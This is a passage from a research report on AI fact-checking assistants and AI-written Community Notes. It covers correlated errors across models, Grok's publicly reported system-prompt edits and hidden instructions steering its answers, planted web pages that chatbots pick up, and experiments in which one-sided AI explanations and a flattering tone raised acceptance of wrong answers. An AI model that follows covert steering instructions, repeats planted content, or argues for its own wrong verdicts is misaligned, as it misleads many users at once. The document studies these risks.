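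Miller and colleagues describe AI writing as an addition to human work. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42 percent had notes only from AI writers and 30 percent only from people. But someone who sees a good AI note under a post has little reason to write another, so people might have written notes for some of the 42 percent if AI had not. When the Community Writer and someone else both proposed notes on a post, the program's note came first 60 percent of the time, excluding posts where it had deleted its note. Even if people would eventually have written about the same posts, many readers benefited from an earlier note.

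### Drafts that people revise

In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes. An experienced note writer flags a post, Grok drafts a note, and contributors rate it and suggest changes. Grok may then write a new version, and is more likely to do so when raters have found the current one unhelpful. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter et al., 2026) analyses all 19,146 versions that had appeared on 10,600 posts by early May.

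About 40 percent of the suggestions challenged a claim, and 21 percent concerned whether the post needed a note. Almost half gave no link or anything else that anyone could check. Grok adopted 38 percent of the criticisms of sources but only 1 percent of the suggestions that expressed a moral or personal judgment. Five percent of suggestions objected to the use of AI in Community Notes, and Grok rarely acted on those.

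The final versions scored significantly higher than the first drafts. The largest gains followed suggestions that challenged a claim or questioned whether the note was needed. Suggestions from people at the political extremes brought smaller gains. However, Grok mainly rewrites drafts that scored badly, and some of these would have scored better the next time by chance. De and colleagues had no comparison group of drafts that Grok revised without human suggestions, so not all of the improvement can be credited to the feedback.

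Few collaborative notes reach the public. Contributors rated 1.8 percent of them helpful, compared with 14.1 percent of other AI notes and 9.0 percent of human notes. The figure may count each version separately, but even then at most 3.3 percent of the posts got a collaborative note rated helpful. One likely cause is a shortage of ratings. The median collaborative note had five raters, compared with 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human notes. Only 41 percent of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second, so ratings for an improved draft have to be collected almost from scratch.

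Collaborative notes still extend coverage, since 76.5 percent of the posts had no other proposed note. De and colleagues could not tell whether these posts were harder to check or attracted a different group of contributors. Of the people involved, 83 percent had already earned the right to write notes, so the format has brought in few newcomers even though suggesting an edit is easier than writing a note.

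### Meta's and TikTok's versions

Meta ended its fact-checking partnerships in the United States in 2025 and introduced its own Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, based on X's algorithm. *Facebook Community Notes* reports that contributors to Meta's system can't change a rating after giving it. Meta published 6 percent of proposed notes, according to a 2026 assessment by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions (cited in Laprevotte). The Board found the system too slow and too easy to manipulate to extend to other countries.

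TikTok's version, Footnotes, had 80,000 contributors in 2025. Indicator reports that Meta and TikTok publish far less data than X. Outside researchers therefore can't repeat most of the analyses above for either company, or tell whether its notes reach the people who most need them.

### Which readers gain

Notes seem well suited to narrowing the verification gap, because they require no effort and everyone who sees the post gets the same text. In the simple model, *c* would be the share of claims that already have a note when a person sees them. If people with weak and strong checking skills see notes equally often and are equally likely to believe them, the gap shrinks by that share.

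Very few encounters with misleading posts have included a note. In an older study that Laprevotte cites, 91 percent of posts with at least one proposed note never had one displayed. If 80 percent of engagement with the rest came before the note appeared, only about 2 percent of encounters with posts that had a proposed note included a displayed one. A gap of 15 points would then narrow by about 0.3 points, and even ten times as many timely notes would narrow it by less than three. This calculation treats all posts as equally popular and leaves out people who benefit without reading a note, because it slowed a misleading post's spread and they never saw the post.

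AI writers can increase the number of notes, but their notes may be harder for some people to read. Li and Bakker's AI notes averaged 36 words and required about a tenth-grade reading level, while the human notes averaged 27 words and a seventh-grade level. These grade levels come from a formula based on word and sentence length, so the difference doesn't prove that people understood the AI notes less well. Testing AI notes on readers with little schooling would still be worthwhile, because corrections are likely to matter most to them.

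The bridging algorithm protects people on each political side from notes that only their opponents accept. It also lets each side block corrections of its own false claims, which people on that side are the most likely to see and believe. AI writers seem to reduce this problem but not eliminate it. In the R Street Institute's data, X displayed 15.8 percent of AI notes on political topics and 5.7 percent of human ones, though the AI writers may have chosen easier claims. Li and Bakker's results suggest that moderate and left-leaning readers would find AI notes more helpful than human ones, while right-leaning readers would find them about equally helpful.

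Speakers of less covered languages are the least certain to benefit. The Community Writer is configured to write in the language of the post, but X rejects collaborative drafts that are not in English. Indicator found that the languages and topics of AI notes reflect how their operators set up the programs. Writing more notes would not be enough, because to appear, a note needs about ten ratings from people who can read it and who hold different viewpoints.

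Japan has an active group of contributors. In 2025, the number of people writing notes each month fell by 8.4 percent worldwide but grew by 8 percent in Japanese, according to Indicator. Japanese contributors' notes were also far more likely than the global average to be rated helpful. None of these studies compares how many misleading posts get a note in each language, so the size of the difference for readers is unknown.

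### Whether human writers and raters stay

People were already leaving before AI writers produced many notes. Indicator reported in October 2025 that only 29 percent of those who started writing in the first half of 2023 were still active two years later. The most active 1 percent of writers were already producing almost a third of all helpful notes in 2024.

Human note writing did not collapse immediately after AI writers arrived. According to the R Street Institute, people wrote about 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month from September 2025 to March 2026, with no clear decline. Occasional writers could still have left during this period if the most active ones wrote enough to make up the difference. The period also ended before AI contributors were writing half of the displayed notes.

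A later decline is plausible because success keeps people writing. Laprevotte cites a study in which people were far more likely to write again if X displayed their first note. If AI writers usually get to a post first, newcomers may have fewer chances to succeed. People may also stop requesting or writing notes if Grok has already answered in the thread. Zhou and Hou's analysis suggests that some people did this after Grok launched on X.

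Raters matter even more, because neither human nor AI notes can appear without them. Their time is already short. Of the notes waiting for ratings, 54 percent have fewer than ten. In the R Street Institute's data, AI notes used raters' time more efficiently on average, with 304 ratings for each displayed AI note and 908 for each displayed human one. Miller and colleagues expect volunteers to stay longer when more of their ratings lead to a displayed note, but they did not test this. Volunteers may instead leave sooner if they tire of reading notes they consider unnecessary. The R Street Institute counted about 277,000 ratings that dismissed an AI note for that reason.

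## Incidents and dependencies that turn one assistant into a single point of failure

By May 2026, eight AI contributors were writing half of the Community Notes that X displayed, and people who want a faster answer can ask one of a handful of popular assistants. Each of these systems is a single point of failure, because if it makes a mistake or someone with an agenda takes control of it, it can mislead a great many people about the same claim at once.

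### A thousand people with one assistant

Suppose 1,000 people check a claim independently, and each has a 90 percent chance of judging it correctly. About 100 of them will be wrong, and rarely more than 130, so the majority is practically certain to be right. If all 1,000 instead adopt the verdict of one assistant that is right 90 percent of the time, they will all be wrong on about one claim in ten.

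Average accuracy is 90 percent whether people check claims separately or all ask the same assistant. The shared assistant also removes the verification gap, since everyone is equally accurate. But when people check separately, someone who gets a claim wrong will find that nine in ten acquaintances disagree, and may check again. If they all rely on the same assistant, they all get the same claims wrong, so nobody disagrees and the group can no longer correct the mistake.

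An error rate of 10 percent is plausible. *GauntletScore* (2026), a paper on an automated fact-checking system, cites an October 2026 leaderboard on which the latest OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI models had hallucination rates between 6.5 and 19.2 percent. The leaderboard measures how often a model adds claims that the document it was given does not support, which is related to, but different from, how often it gives wrong verdicts.

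In reality, only some people adopt an assistant's verdict. Let *s* be their share, and let everyone else check separately with accuracy *h*. On a claim that the assistant gets wrong, the majority is wrong too if

s > (h − 0.5) / h

If the people the assistant doesn't mislead are right 90 percent of the time, it has to mislead 44 percent of the population before the majority is wrong. If they are right 60 percent of the time, about the average in the Truth Quest survey, misleading 17 percent is enough. The assistant can therefore make the majority wrong much more easily in a population that is weak at checking claims.

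Chatbots are probably still below these thresholds for most claims. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, reports that only 8 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center they used chatbots for information about the 2026 elections. Those people presumably used several different chatbots. AI summaries in search results come closer, because 60 percent of US adults say they read them, though readers don't necessarily accept a summary's verdict.

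### Why several assistants may count as one or two

Asking several assistants would restore some of the crowd's protection if they made mistakes on different claims. Researchers measure the overlap with the correlation between errors, written ρ. It is 0 when one assistant's mistakes are unrelated to another's, and 1 when both always fail on the same claims. The effective number of independent assistants among *n* is

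n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from the statistics of averages. When errors overlap, the average error of *n* assistants varies as much as the average error of this smaller number of independent ones. Five assistants with a ρ of 0.6 count as 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5, independent assistants. Adding more barely helps, because the count cannot exceed 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7.

The same overlap makes a second opinion less useful. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a formula for how often two checkers are wrong together. If both have an error rate of *p*, the formula simplifies to p² + ρp(1 − p), where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Two assistants that are each wrong on 10 percent of claims, with a ρ of 0.6, are both wrong on 6.4 percent. If they only answer "true" or "false", they agree on 92.8 percent of claims, and a user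 who trusts those shared verdicts will be misled on 6.9 percent of them. The error rate would be 10 percent with one assistant and 1.2 percent with two whose errors are independent.

### Measured correlations between models

The most current measurements come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, by Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026). They had models choose the better of two answers to a prompt and compared the choices with reference labels. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine somewhat older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether one sentence followed from another, and used the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer.

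| Systems | Average accuracy | ρ | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 of 3 |
| Three Gemini models (Hossain and colleagues) | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 of 3 |
| Five small open models, each with two prompts (Hossain and colleagues) | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 of 10 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 68% | 0.39 | 2.2 of 9 |

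The three leading models come from competing companies, yet they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would have. Adding more independent models helps only if they are also accurate. The small models were more independent, but mainly in that their many mistakes were scattered. When Hossain and colleagues pooled five of them with six leading models, the effective number rose to 3.8, but the majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

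Agreement among all nine of Kohli's models was weaker evidence than it looked. When they agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, and all nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of the items. Human annotators had an effective number of 5.8 by the same measure.

Neither study tested how well models check news claims. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) came closer, using 300 claims from fact-checking organisations and a fixed set of evidence for each. A Qwen model and a Gemma model, developed by different companies, were both wrong on 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. Many of these shared errors were probably verdicts of "not enough information", which both models gave far more often than a smaller Qwen model did. Such a verdict leaves the user without an answer, which is less harmful than a false one.

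Choosing assistants from different companies helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open models using classifiers that infer a model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

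Taking a majority vote among models has a similar limit. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. A user who consulted all 15 would nearly always have seen the right answer but would have had no reliable way to identify it.

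The effective number can be too high for the hardest questions. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models a set of mathematics problems, and 5.2 percent of the problems were solved by none of them, compared with the 2.3 percent predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. The unsolved group contained only 17 problems, so the size of the discrepancy is uncertain.

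*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models than among weak ones. As assistants improve, they make fewer mistakes, but they may all share a larger proportion of the mistakes that remain.

Assistants with live search may be more independent than these figures suggest, because they can find different pages. In Wack and Warren's comparison on X, Grok and a Perplexity model reached opposite conclusions on 16 percent of the posts. Two assistants with an error rate of 10 percent and an error correlation (ρ) of 0.6 would disagree on about 7 percent, so the live systems either err more than 10 percent of the time or have less correlated errors.

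### Changes to Grok's instructions

Each assistant's operator places a set of instructions, called a system prompt, before every conversation. One edit to the prompt can change the answers all users get, and the best-documented examples involve Grok.

In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed this and said an employee had made the change without asking anyone, according to Fortune (2025). On May 14, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated threads, including one where a baseball podcast's account had asked about a player's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on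 a political topic. xAI then promised to publish its system prompts, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments* (2025).

Musk also intervened openly. When Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates, one of his concerns (Here & Now, *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself*, 2025). In July 2025, xAI instructed Grok to assume that some media information is biased, according to Fortune. That month the programmer Simon Willison found that Grok 4 looked up Musk's posts before answering some controversial questions (Techdirt, *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform*, 2025). xAI responded by changing the prompt again, this time telling Grok to give its own reasoned perspective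 (Willison, 2025).

The New York Times tested the effect of these edits by asking Grok 41 political questions under the successive prompts (The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*). By July 11, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues (FlowingData, 2025). An owner can evidently shift an assistant's answers without fully controlling where they end up.

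These questions were about opinions, so the test does not show that Grok became less accurate. The instructions about sources matter more for fact-checking, because they affect which evidence Grok uses. None of these reports measures how Grok's verdicts on factual claims changed with each prompt. Renault and colleagues found that between February and September 2025, a period that covers all of these edits, Grok rated posts by Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often than posts by Democratic-leaning ones. If the edits made Grok more lenient toward Republicans, they did not remove that difference.

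Users discovered these changes quickly because Grok answers in public and the effects were often absurd. A small shift in private chats would be harder to notice. Published prompts help, but perhaps only partly. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that in October 2026, researchers from the design studio Convovo saw additional instructions, hidden from users, in some Grok requests.

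Convovo asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races in the US midterm elections. Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92 percent of its answers, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97 percent, and they agreed in fewer than 10 percent of the races (Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026)). Grok's willingness to choose seems to have depended heavily on its searches, because without web access it declined in 27 of 30 cases. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and a prompt that demanded a choice, whereas the consumer apps refused to pick.

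A choice of candidate has no correct answer, so these picks are not errors, but they show that two assistants can share many factual mistakes and still lean in opposite political directions. For someone worried about an owner's influence, a rival company's assistant is therefore a much better second opinion than the correlations above suggest.

### Planted pages and breaking news

Outsiders who can't edit an assistant's system prompt can still publish pages for it to find. NewsGuard warned in 2025 that networks of malign actors, including Russian disinformation operations, deliberately seed some of the web results that chatbots draw on (beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*). Web search also made the chatbots more accurate on some questions (Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation*, 2025), so switching it off would not be a good solution.

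A planted story can reach users of several assistants at once if those assistants all search the same web. It can also look well supported, because a network can publish it on many sites. A hundred copies of one article are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1), so they count as one piece of evidence. The system in *GauntletScore* counts evidence from the same origin only once. A person can do the same by tracing the copies back to their source.

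Assistants can fail together in the first hours of a war or disaster, even if no one has planted false information, because reliable reports don't exist yet. The news agency AFP reported that during the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in 2025, many people asked chatbots to verify what they saw online and received more falsehoods (*Hey chatbot, is this true?*, carried in The Star, 2025).

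Full Fact's list of errors from 2026 includes at least nine cases in which systems from two or more companies made the same mistake. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash all treated a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real. Grok and ChatGPT identified a video of a fire in Glasgow as showing Tel Aviv, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly called it an old video. A user who asked all three about the video would at least have received conflicting answers. Full Fact attributes several other errors to Grok alone, so a second assistant might have caught those.

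Some errors also need to be corrected before a deadline. McQue (2026) reports for NPR, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, that chatbots gave voters wrong information about voting before the midterm elections. If a wrong answer leads someone to miss a voting deadline, a later correction won't restore their vote.

### Different products with the same supplier

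Two products with different names may run on the same model. In October 2026, Musk said that Grok Bot, a separate agent from the Grok account that replies on X, would use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*). Someone who checks Grok Bot's answer with Claude could be asking the same model twice. In the experiments by He and colleagues, the left-leaning and right-leaning chatbots drew on different outlets but both ran on GPT-5.1, so any flaw in that model's reasoning would have affected both.

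On X, the overlap is harder to see. Grok replies in threads, and X's own AI note writer uses Grok models to research and draft Community Notes. In June 2026, it wrote 41 percent of all proposed notes. A reader who sees a Grok reply and one of these notes agree may take them for two separate checks, but the second check on the note comes from human raters.

That safeguard works only while a note stays inside the system. In October 2025, an AI note writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note on an MSNBC clip of a large protest in Boston. The note wrongly dated the video to 2017. Raters never approved it, but screenshots spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post that has since disappeared (CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025)). The program later acknowledged the mistake. CJR also found AI notes that were wrong about Donald Trump being the sitting president, but raters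 kept those notes from appearing.

### Dependence on professional fact-checkers

Assistants also depend on the people who investigate claims. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* examines one such dependence during the 2026 war in Iran. ASL19 is the organisation behind Factnameh, the only Persian-language signatory to the International Fact-Checking Network, which sets standards for fact-checking.

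Grok mentioned Factnameh in three replies on February 27, the day before the war began, then in 147 on February 28 and 214 on March 1. By the ceasefire on April 8, it had mentioned Factnameh 560 times in 17 languages. Factnameh published 92 fact-checks and investigations in that time, so Grok mentioned it about six times for each one.

Many of the replies concerned a missile strike that killed 160 children and five staff members at a girls' school in Minab. Posts on X claimed the footage came from earlier attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh traced key footage to the school, and Grok repeatedly cited its findings. This small newsroom's work helped people in many countries recognise true reports, including people who could not read Persian and had probably never heard of Factnameh.

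The count does not measure how often Grok was right. ASL19 collected only replies that mentioned Factnameh and notes that Grok sometimes failed to recognise manipulated material. ASL19 also has an interest in showing that its work matters. But if Factnameh had closed before the war, Grok would have lost this evidence in all 17 languages at once.

Full Fact (2025) warned in its annual report that fact-checking organisations around the world were under unprecedented pressure and that many might not survive. Meta ended its partnerships with US fact-checkers that year. Assistants may add to the pressure because they draw on pages that their users never visit, and publishers with fewer readers have a harder time attracting advertisers and donors.

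Publishers can block AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. In a survey that ASL19 cites, 14.6 percent of fact-checking organisations did so, and another 22.6 percent did not know whether they did. Blocking may protect a publisher's traffic, but it can also leave an assistant with a rumour and without the reporting that disproves it. ASL19 recommends that fact-checkers allow access and mark up their articles in ClaimReview, a format that helps search engines and apps identify the claim and the verdict. This would improve assistants' answers, but it would not fund the investigations those answers rely on.

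### Who is misled when a shared checker fails

Two groups can have similar average accuracy even when one does much worse on the claims the assistant gets wrong. In the earlier example, the assistant is right 85 percent of the time. The stronger group, whose own accuracy is 75 percent, spots half of the wrong verdicts, and the weaker group spots none. Across all the claims they bring to the assistant, the groups' accuracy differs by less than 6 percentage points. On the claims the assistant gets wrong, accuracy is 37.5 percent for the stronger group and zero for the weaker group.

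A more accurate assistant would fail less often, which would shrink the average difference, but the difference would remain 37.5 points on claims where the assistant still failed. Guo and colleagues' small study gives some support for this pattern. People with little formal education are more likely to know only one place to check a claim. Anyone who relies on the assistant as that one place has nothing to compare its answer with, and people who have lost the habit of checking unaided are in a similar position.

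Even the stronger group in this example is wrong on most of the claims that the assistant gets wrong. How well other tools protect people depends on what has failed:

| What fails | Who is affected | What may still work |
|---|---|---|
| One assistant's instructions | Its users, and readers of its public replies | A rival assistant or an ordinary search |
| A model behind several products | Users of all those products | A product built on another model |
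| Search results full of planted pages | Users of any assistant or search engine that returns them | Checking the source's reputation and tracing copies to their origin |
| Reporting on a breaking story | Almost everyone | Waiting, or tracing an image to an earlier date |
| A fact-checker that closes | Its readers, and users of assistants that relied on it | Another newsroom that knows the language and place |

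Verification skill protects people most against planted pages, because lateral reading and source tracing were designed for that problem. It helps much less when the evidence doesn't exist, and people who know only a dominant foreign language can't easily replace the reporting of a lost local newsroom.

The tools that skilled checkers use now include AI too. In 2025, Full Fact used Google Lens, an image search tool, to look up screenshots from misleading videos it had already checked. The AI overviews above the results gave false or misleading information about videos that supposedly showed the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, the Air India crash and other events. Users could still scroll past the overview to look for earlier copies of the image, but anyone who stopped at the overview got an AI-generated answer despite using the right technique.

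### Older shared sources and central corrections

People depended on shared sources long before AI assistants. Everyone who relied on a town's only newspaper received its mistakes, and a false statement in a popular encyclopedia could mislead many schoolchildren. Search engines concentrated the risk further. In the experiments by Aslett and colleagues, people who searched for the same unusual phrase on Google encountered the same data void. It is therefore fairer to compare a shared assistant with these sources than with 1,000 people who each investigate a claim independently, which rarely happens.

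Mistakes are also easier to correct when people share a checker. If 100 people out of 1,000 have each made their own mistake, someone has to find and persuade all 100. If one assistant has misled everyone, its operator can correct the answer for all later users with a single change. Grok's replies about South Africa lasted only a few hours. A fact-checker's article can also correct the assistant's answer without the operator doing anything, if the assistant finds it.

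Such repairs don't always happen. Full Fact kept asking the assistants about some claims after publishing its articles, and several errors persisted. Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still accepted the fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission, and Grok still accepted the human chain in Iran. Anyone who can correct an assistant for all its users at once can also use that control to mislead them, as the changes to Grok's prompt show.

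Fixing an assistant's error also doesn't help people who already have the wrong answer. A newspaper can print a correction where the same readers are likely to see it, but a person who asked a chatbot last week will usually learn of the mistake only by asking again. Errors are also harder to spot in chatbot answers than in an encyclopedia article, where everyone sees the same text and any reader who knows better can point out an error for the rest. Chatbot answers are private and vary slightly from person to person, which makes it harder to notice that thousands of people have received the same false claim.

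## Experiments on which assistant behavior helps people check for themselves

When an assistant gives a wrong answer in a private chat, usually only the user can catch it. Additions to the answer, such as a source passage, an explanation, a confidence score or a friendly remark, can make the error easier or harder to catch. Researchers have mostly tested these features while people still had the assistant, so the results show how accurate people are with its help. In the experiments that tested people again later, even Socratic dialogue and guided exploration had no clear lasting benefit.

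A feature supports appropriate reliance only if it helps people reject wrong answers without making them reject right ones, so both rates matter.

### Passages and explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 162 US adults 15 AI-generated answers to questions about three science news articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. They deliberately made 30 percent of the answers wrong. One group checked the answers against the full article. A second group saw three paragraphs that a simple word-matching program had picked from the article, and a third saw an explanation by gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from 2025.

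| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The rows for wrong answers caught and right answers accepted are calculated from the other rows. If *D* is the share of wrong answers that people caught, accuracy minus acceptance equals 0.3(2D − 1). The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but people with explanations caught significantly fewer errors than each of the other groups. They also trusted the AI's answers more, but trusted the explanations no more than the other groups trusted the passages or the article.

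Irons and colleagues conclude that passages are a reasonable compromise between speed and accuracy, but that depends on how often the AI is wrong. If it erred on 10 percent of answers and people still accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, those shown explanations would judge about 92 percent of answers correctly, those shown the full article 89 percent, and those shown passages 84 percent. Someone who accepted every answer would score 90 percent, so passages would do more harm than good, because people who saw them rejected one right answer in six.

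People's habits would probably change, since they might reject fewer answers from an AI they knew to be reliable. The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences, because a person who doubts a right answer may look further and learn that it was right, while a person who accepts a wrong one has no reason to keep checking.

The explanations in this experiment were one-sided because the researchers instructed the model to justify each answer, although it still explained why some wrong answers were wrong. Participants were told that a different AI would check each answer. An explanation that weighed the evidence fairly might do less damage. Still, an assistant explaining its own verdict will often just list reasons for it, as the model did here.

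The three groups were about equally accurate on short answers, such as a place name, but on lists and summaries, people with the full article did significantly better than people with explanations. People with passages may have rejected so many right answers because three paragraphs can leave out something that a summary depends on.

These results describe people who look at the material they are given, because the researchers excluded participants who mostly didn't open it. Outside a laboratory, getting people to open it is a large part of the problem. In *Show me the evidence*, 208 crowdworkers judged eight claims with help from Qwen2.5-14B, a small model from 2024, and could click to reveal two pieces of evidence in the same window. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 64 percent of them opened both pieces for every claim, and only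 three people never opened any. In an earlier experiment that provided links to outside pages, participants opened a link only 22 to 28 percent of the time. The tasks differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that people will read evidence if they don't have to leave the page.

Participants in *Show me the evidence* rated the evidence as the most useful information they had, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used it less when they also had an explanation, but returned to it when the explanation seemed weak. The more people trusted the AI, the more they relied on its explanations rather than the evidence. So the users most likely to accept a wrong verdict relied least on the evidence that could have shown them it was wrong.

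### Citations that nobody opens

A citation can make an answer more believable even if no one checks it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations raised trust even when they were random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, though they may have been more doubtful to begin with.

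*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) replaced one of the links in some answers with a broken or irrelevant one. Across 5,495 ratings, this had no statistically significant effect on participants' trust in the answer or their willingness to share it. Most participants had probably not tried the links. People who do try them can learn from a bad one. In a later experiment on medical questions, participants said that broken or irrelevant links had alerted them to the chatbot's unreliability.

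Checking a citation means asking whether the source is credible and whether it supports the statement. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) measures the two separately. An assistant can accurately repeat a propaganda site's claims, or cite a credible newspaper for something it never printed.

Assistants have made both kinds of mistake. In 2025, NewsGuard found that some chatbots confused established publications with Russian sites imitating them, Axios reported. In an earlier test, the Columbia Journalism Review put 1,600 queries to eight AI search tools, each time giving an excerpt from a news article and asking for the article's headline, publisher, date and URL. The testers used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the article in its first three results, but they concluded that all eight tools were bad at citing news.

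Those tools are now out of date, but unsupported statements are still a problem. In Washington University research on Google's summaries, described by NPR, only a small fraction of the unsupported claims were fabricated, and the rest lacked a citation. A careful reader would therefore have no way to check most of them, which is less harmful than a false statement but still defeats the purpose of citing.

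### Showing where an answer is uncertain

A confidence display could help users decide which answers to check. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested three versions on 192 US adults, who answered eight hard medical questions using fixed responses from GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Half of the responses were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. A third saw uncertain words highlighted in red, and a fourth saw no uncertainty display. Everyone could open the links in the response or search Google.

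| | No display | Whole answer | Claims and arguments | Single words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

None of the displays made people more accurate or changed how long they took. Highlighting single words made people agree with the AI more often. This may be because most words in an answer are not highlighted, so the answer looks mostly safe, but the experiment did not test this.

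The diagram reduced checking. People who saw it clicked a link on 32 percent of questions, compared with 56 percent for people with no display, and searched the web on 25 percent, compared with 34 percent. Villavicencio and colleagues describe this as steering people away from independent checking. But people with the diagram cut back on searches mainly when the AI was right. They searched on 16 percent of those questions and on 34 percent of the questions where the AI was wrong, about the same rate as the group without a display had across all questions.

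People who saw a single uncertainty score reported searching more often when the AI was wrong (51 percent) than when it was right (40 percent), which is what a useful display should encourage. Those who saw highlighted words or no display showed no clear difference. The people who saw a score still didn't get more answers right, perhaps because the questions were hard to settle with a search. One participant reported searching carefully and feeling very confident but got half the answers wrong.

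How an assistant expresses uncertainty also affects how much people rely on its answers. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. Warren and colleagues cite another in which highlighting uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also made people reject more right answers, the same trade-off that appeared with passages.

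Warren and colleagues tested simpler indicators on 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and it came with a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, a sentence about how well sources agreed, or no indicator. The wrong answers contained serious errors, such as a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg.

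People rated right answers only slightly more accurate than wrong ones, 3.78 against 3.63 on a five-point scale. Labeling an answer high-confidence instead of low-confidence raised its rating by the same amount, 0.15. The researchers assigned the labels regardless of whether the answers were right, so the label alone caused this increase. A confidence label can therefore mislead people about as easily as it can inform them, and its value depends on how well the model's confidence tracks its accuracy. In the tests of Chinese models on medical questions, confidence often tracked accuracy poorly.

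Differences between the kinds of indicator were small and disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Trust then fell further, on average, among people who had seen a high-confidence indicator. The experiment measured impressions from a single screenshot, so it cannot show whether any indicator would make people check the answer.

Warren and colleagues' interviews suggest one reason why confidence scores have so little effect. The eight interviewees variously took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, the share of it that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked, so she wouldn't need to. Interviewees also preferred sources that opened within the conversation and showed the exact excerpt behind a statement. This is consistent with *Show me the evidence*, in which most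 people opened evidence that was one click away.

### Warm and conversational answers

Yazan and colleagues tested whether a friendly tone makes errors harder to reject. Their 199 participants used either a neutral chatbot or a warm one, both based on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. The warm chatbot gave the same answers, rewritten with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!"

People's odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot. Their odds of agreeing with a right answer were also almost twice as high, though that result narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth therefore seems to have made people more likely to agree with the chatbot in general. It had no clear effect on how many wrong answers they corrected, partly because a person who rejected the chatbot's choice could still pick one of two other wrong options.

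Warmth also did not clearly affect whether people checked. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. A change in tone or layout can do little to influence people with such fixed habits. Among those who never check, it can only affect whether they believe what they read.

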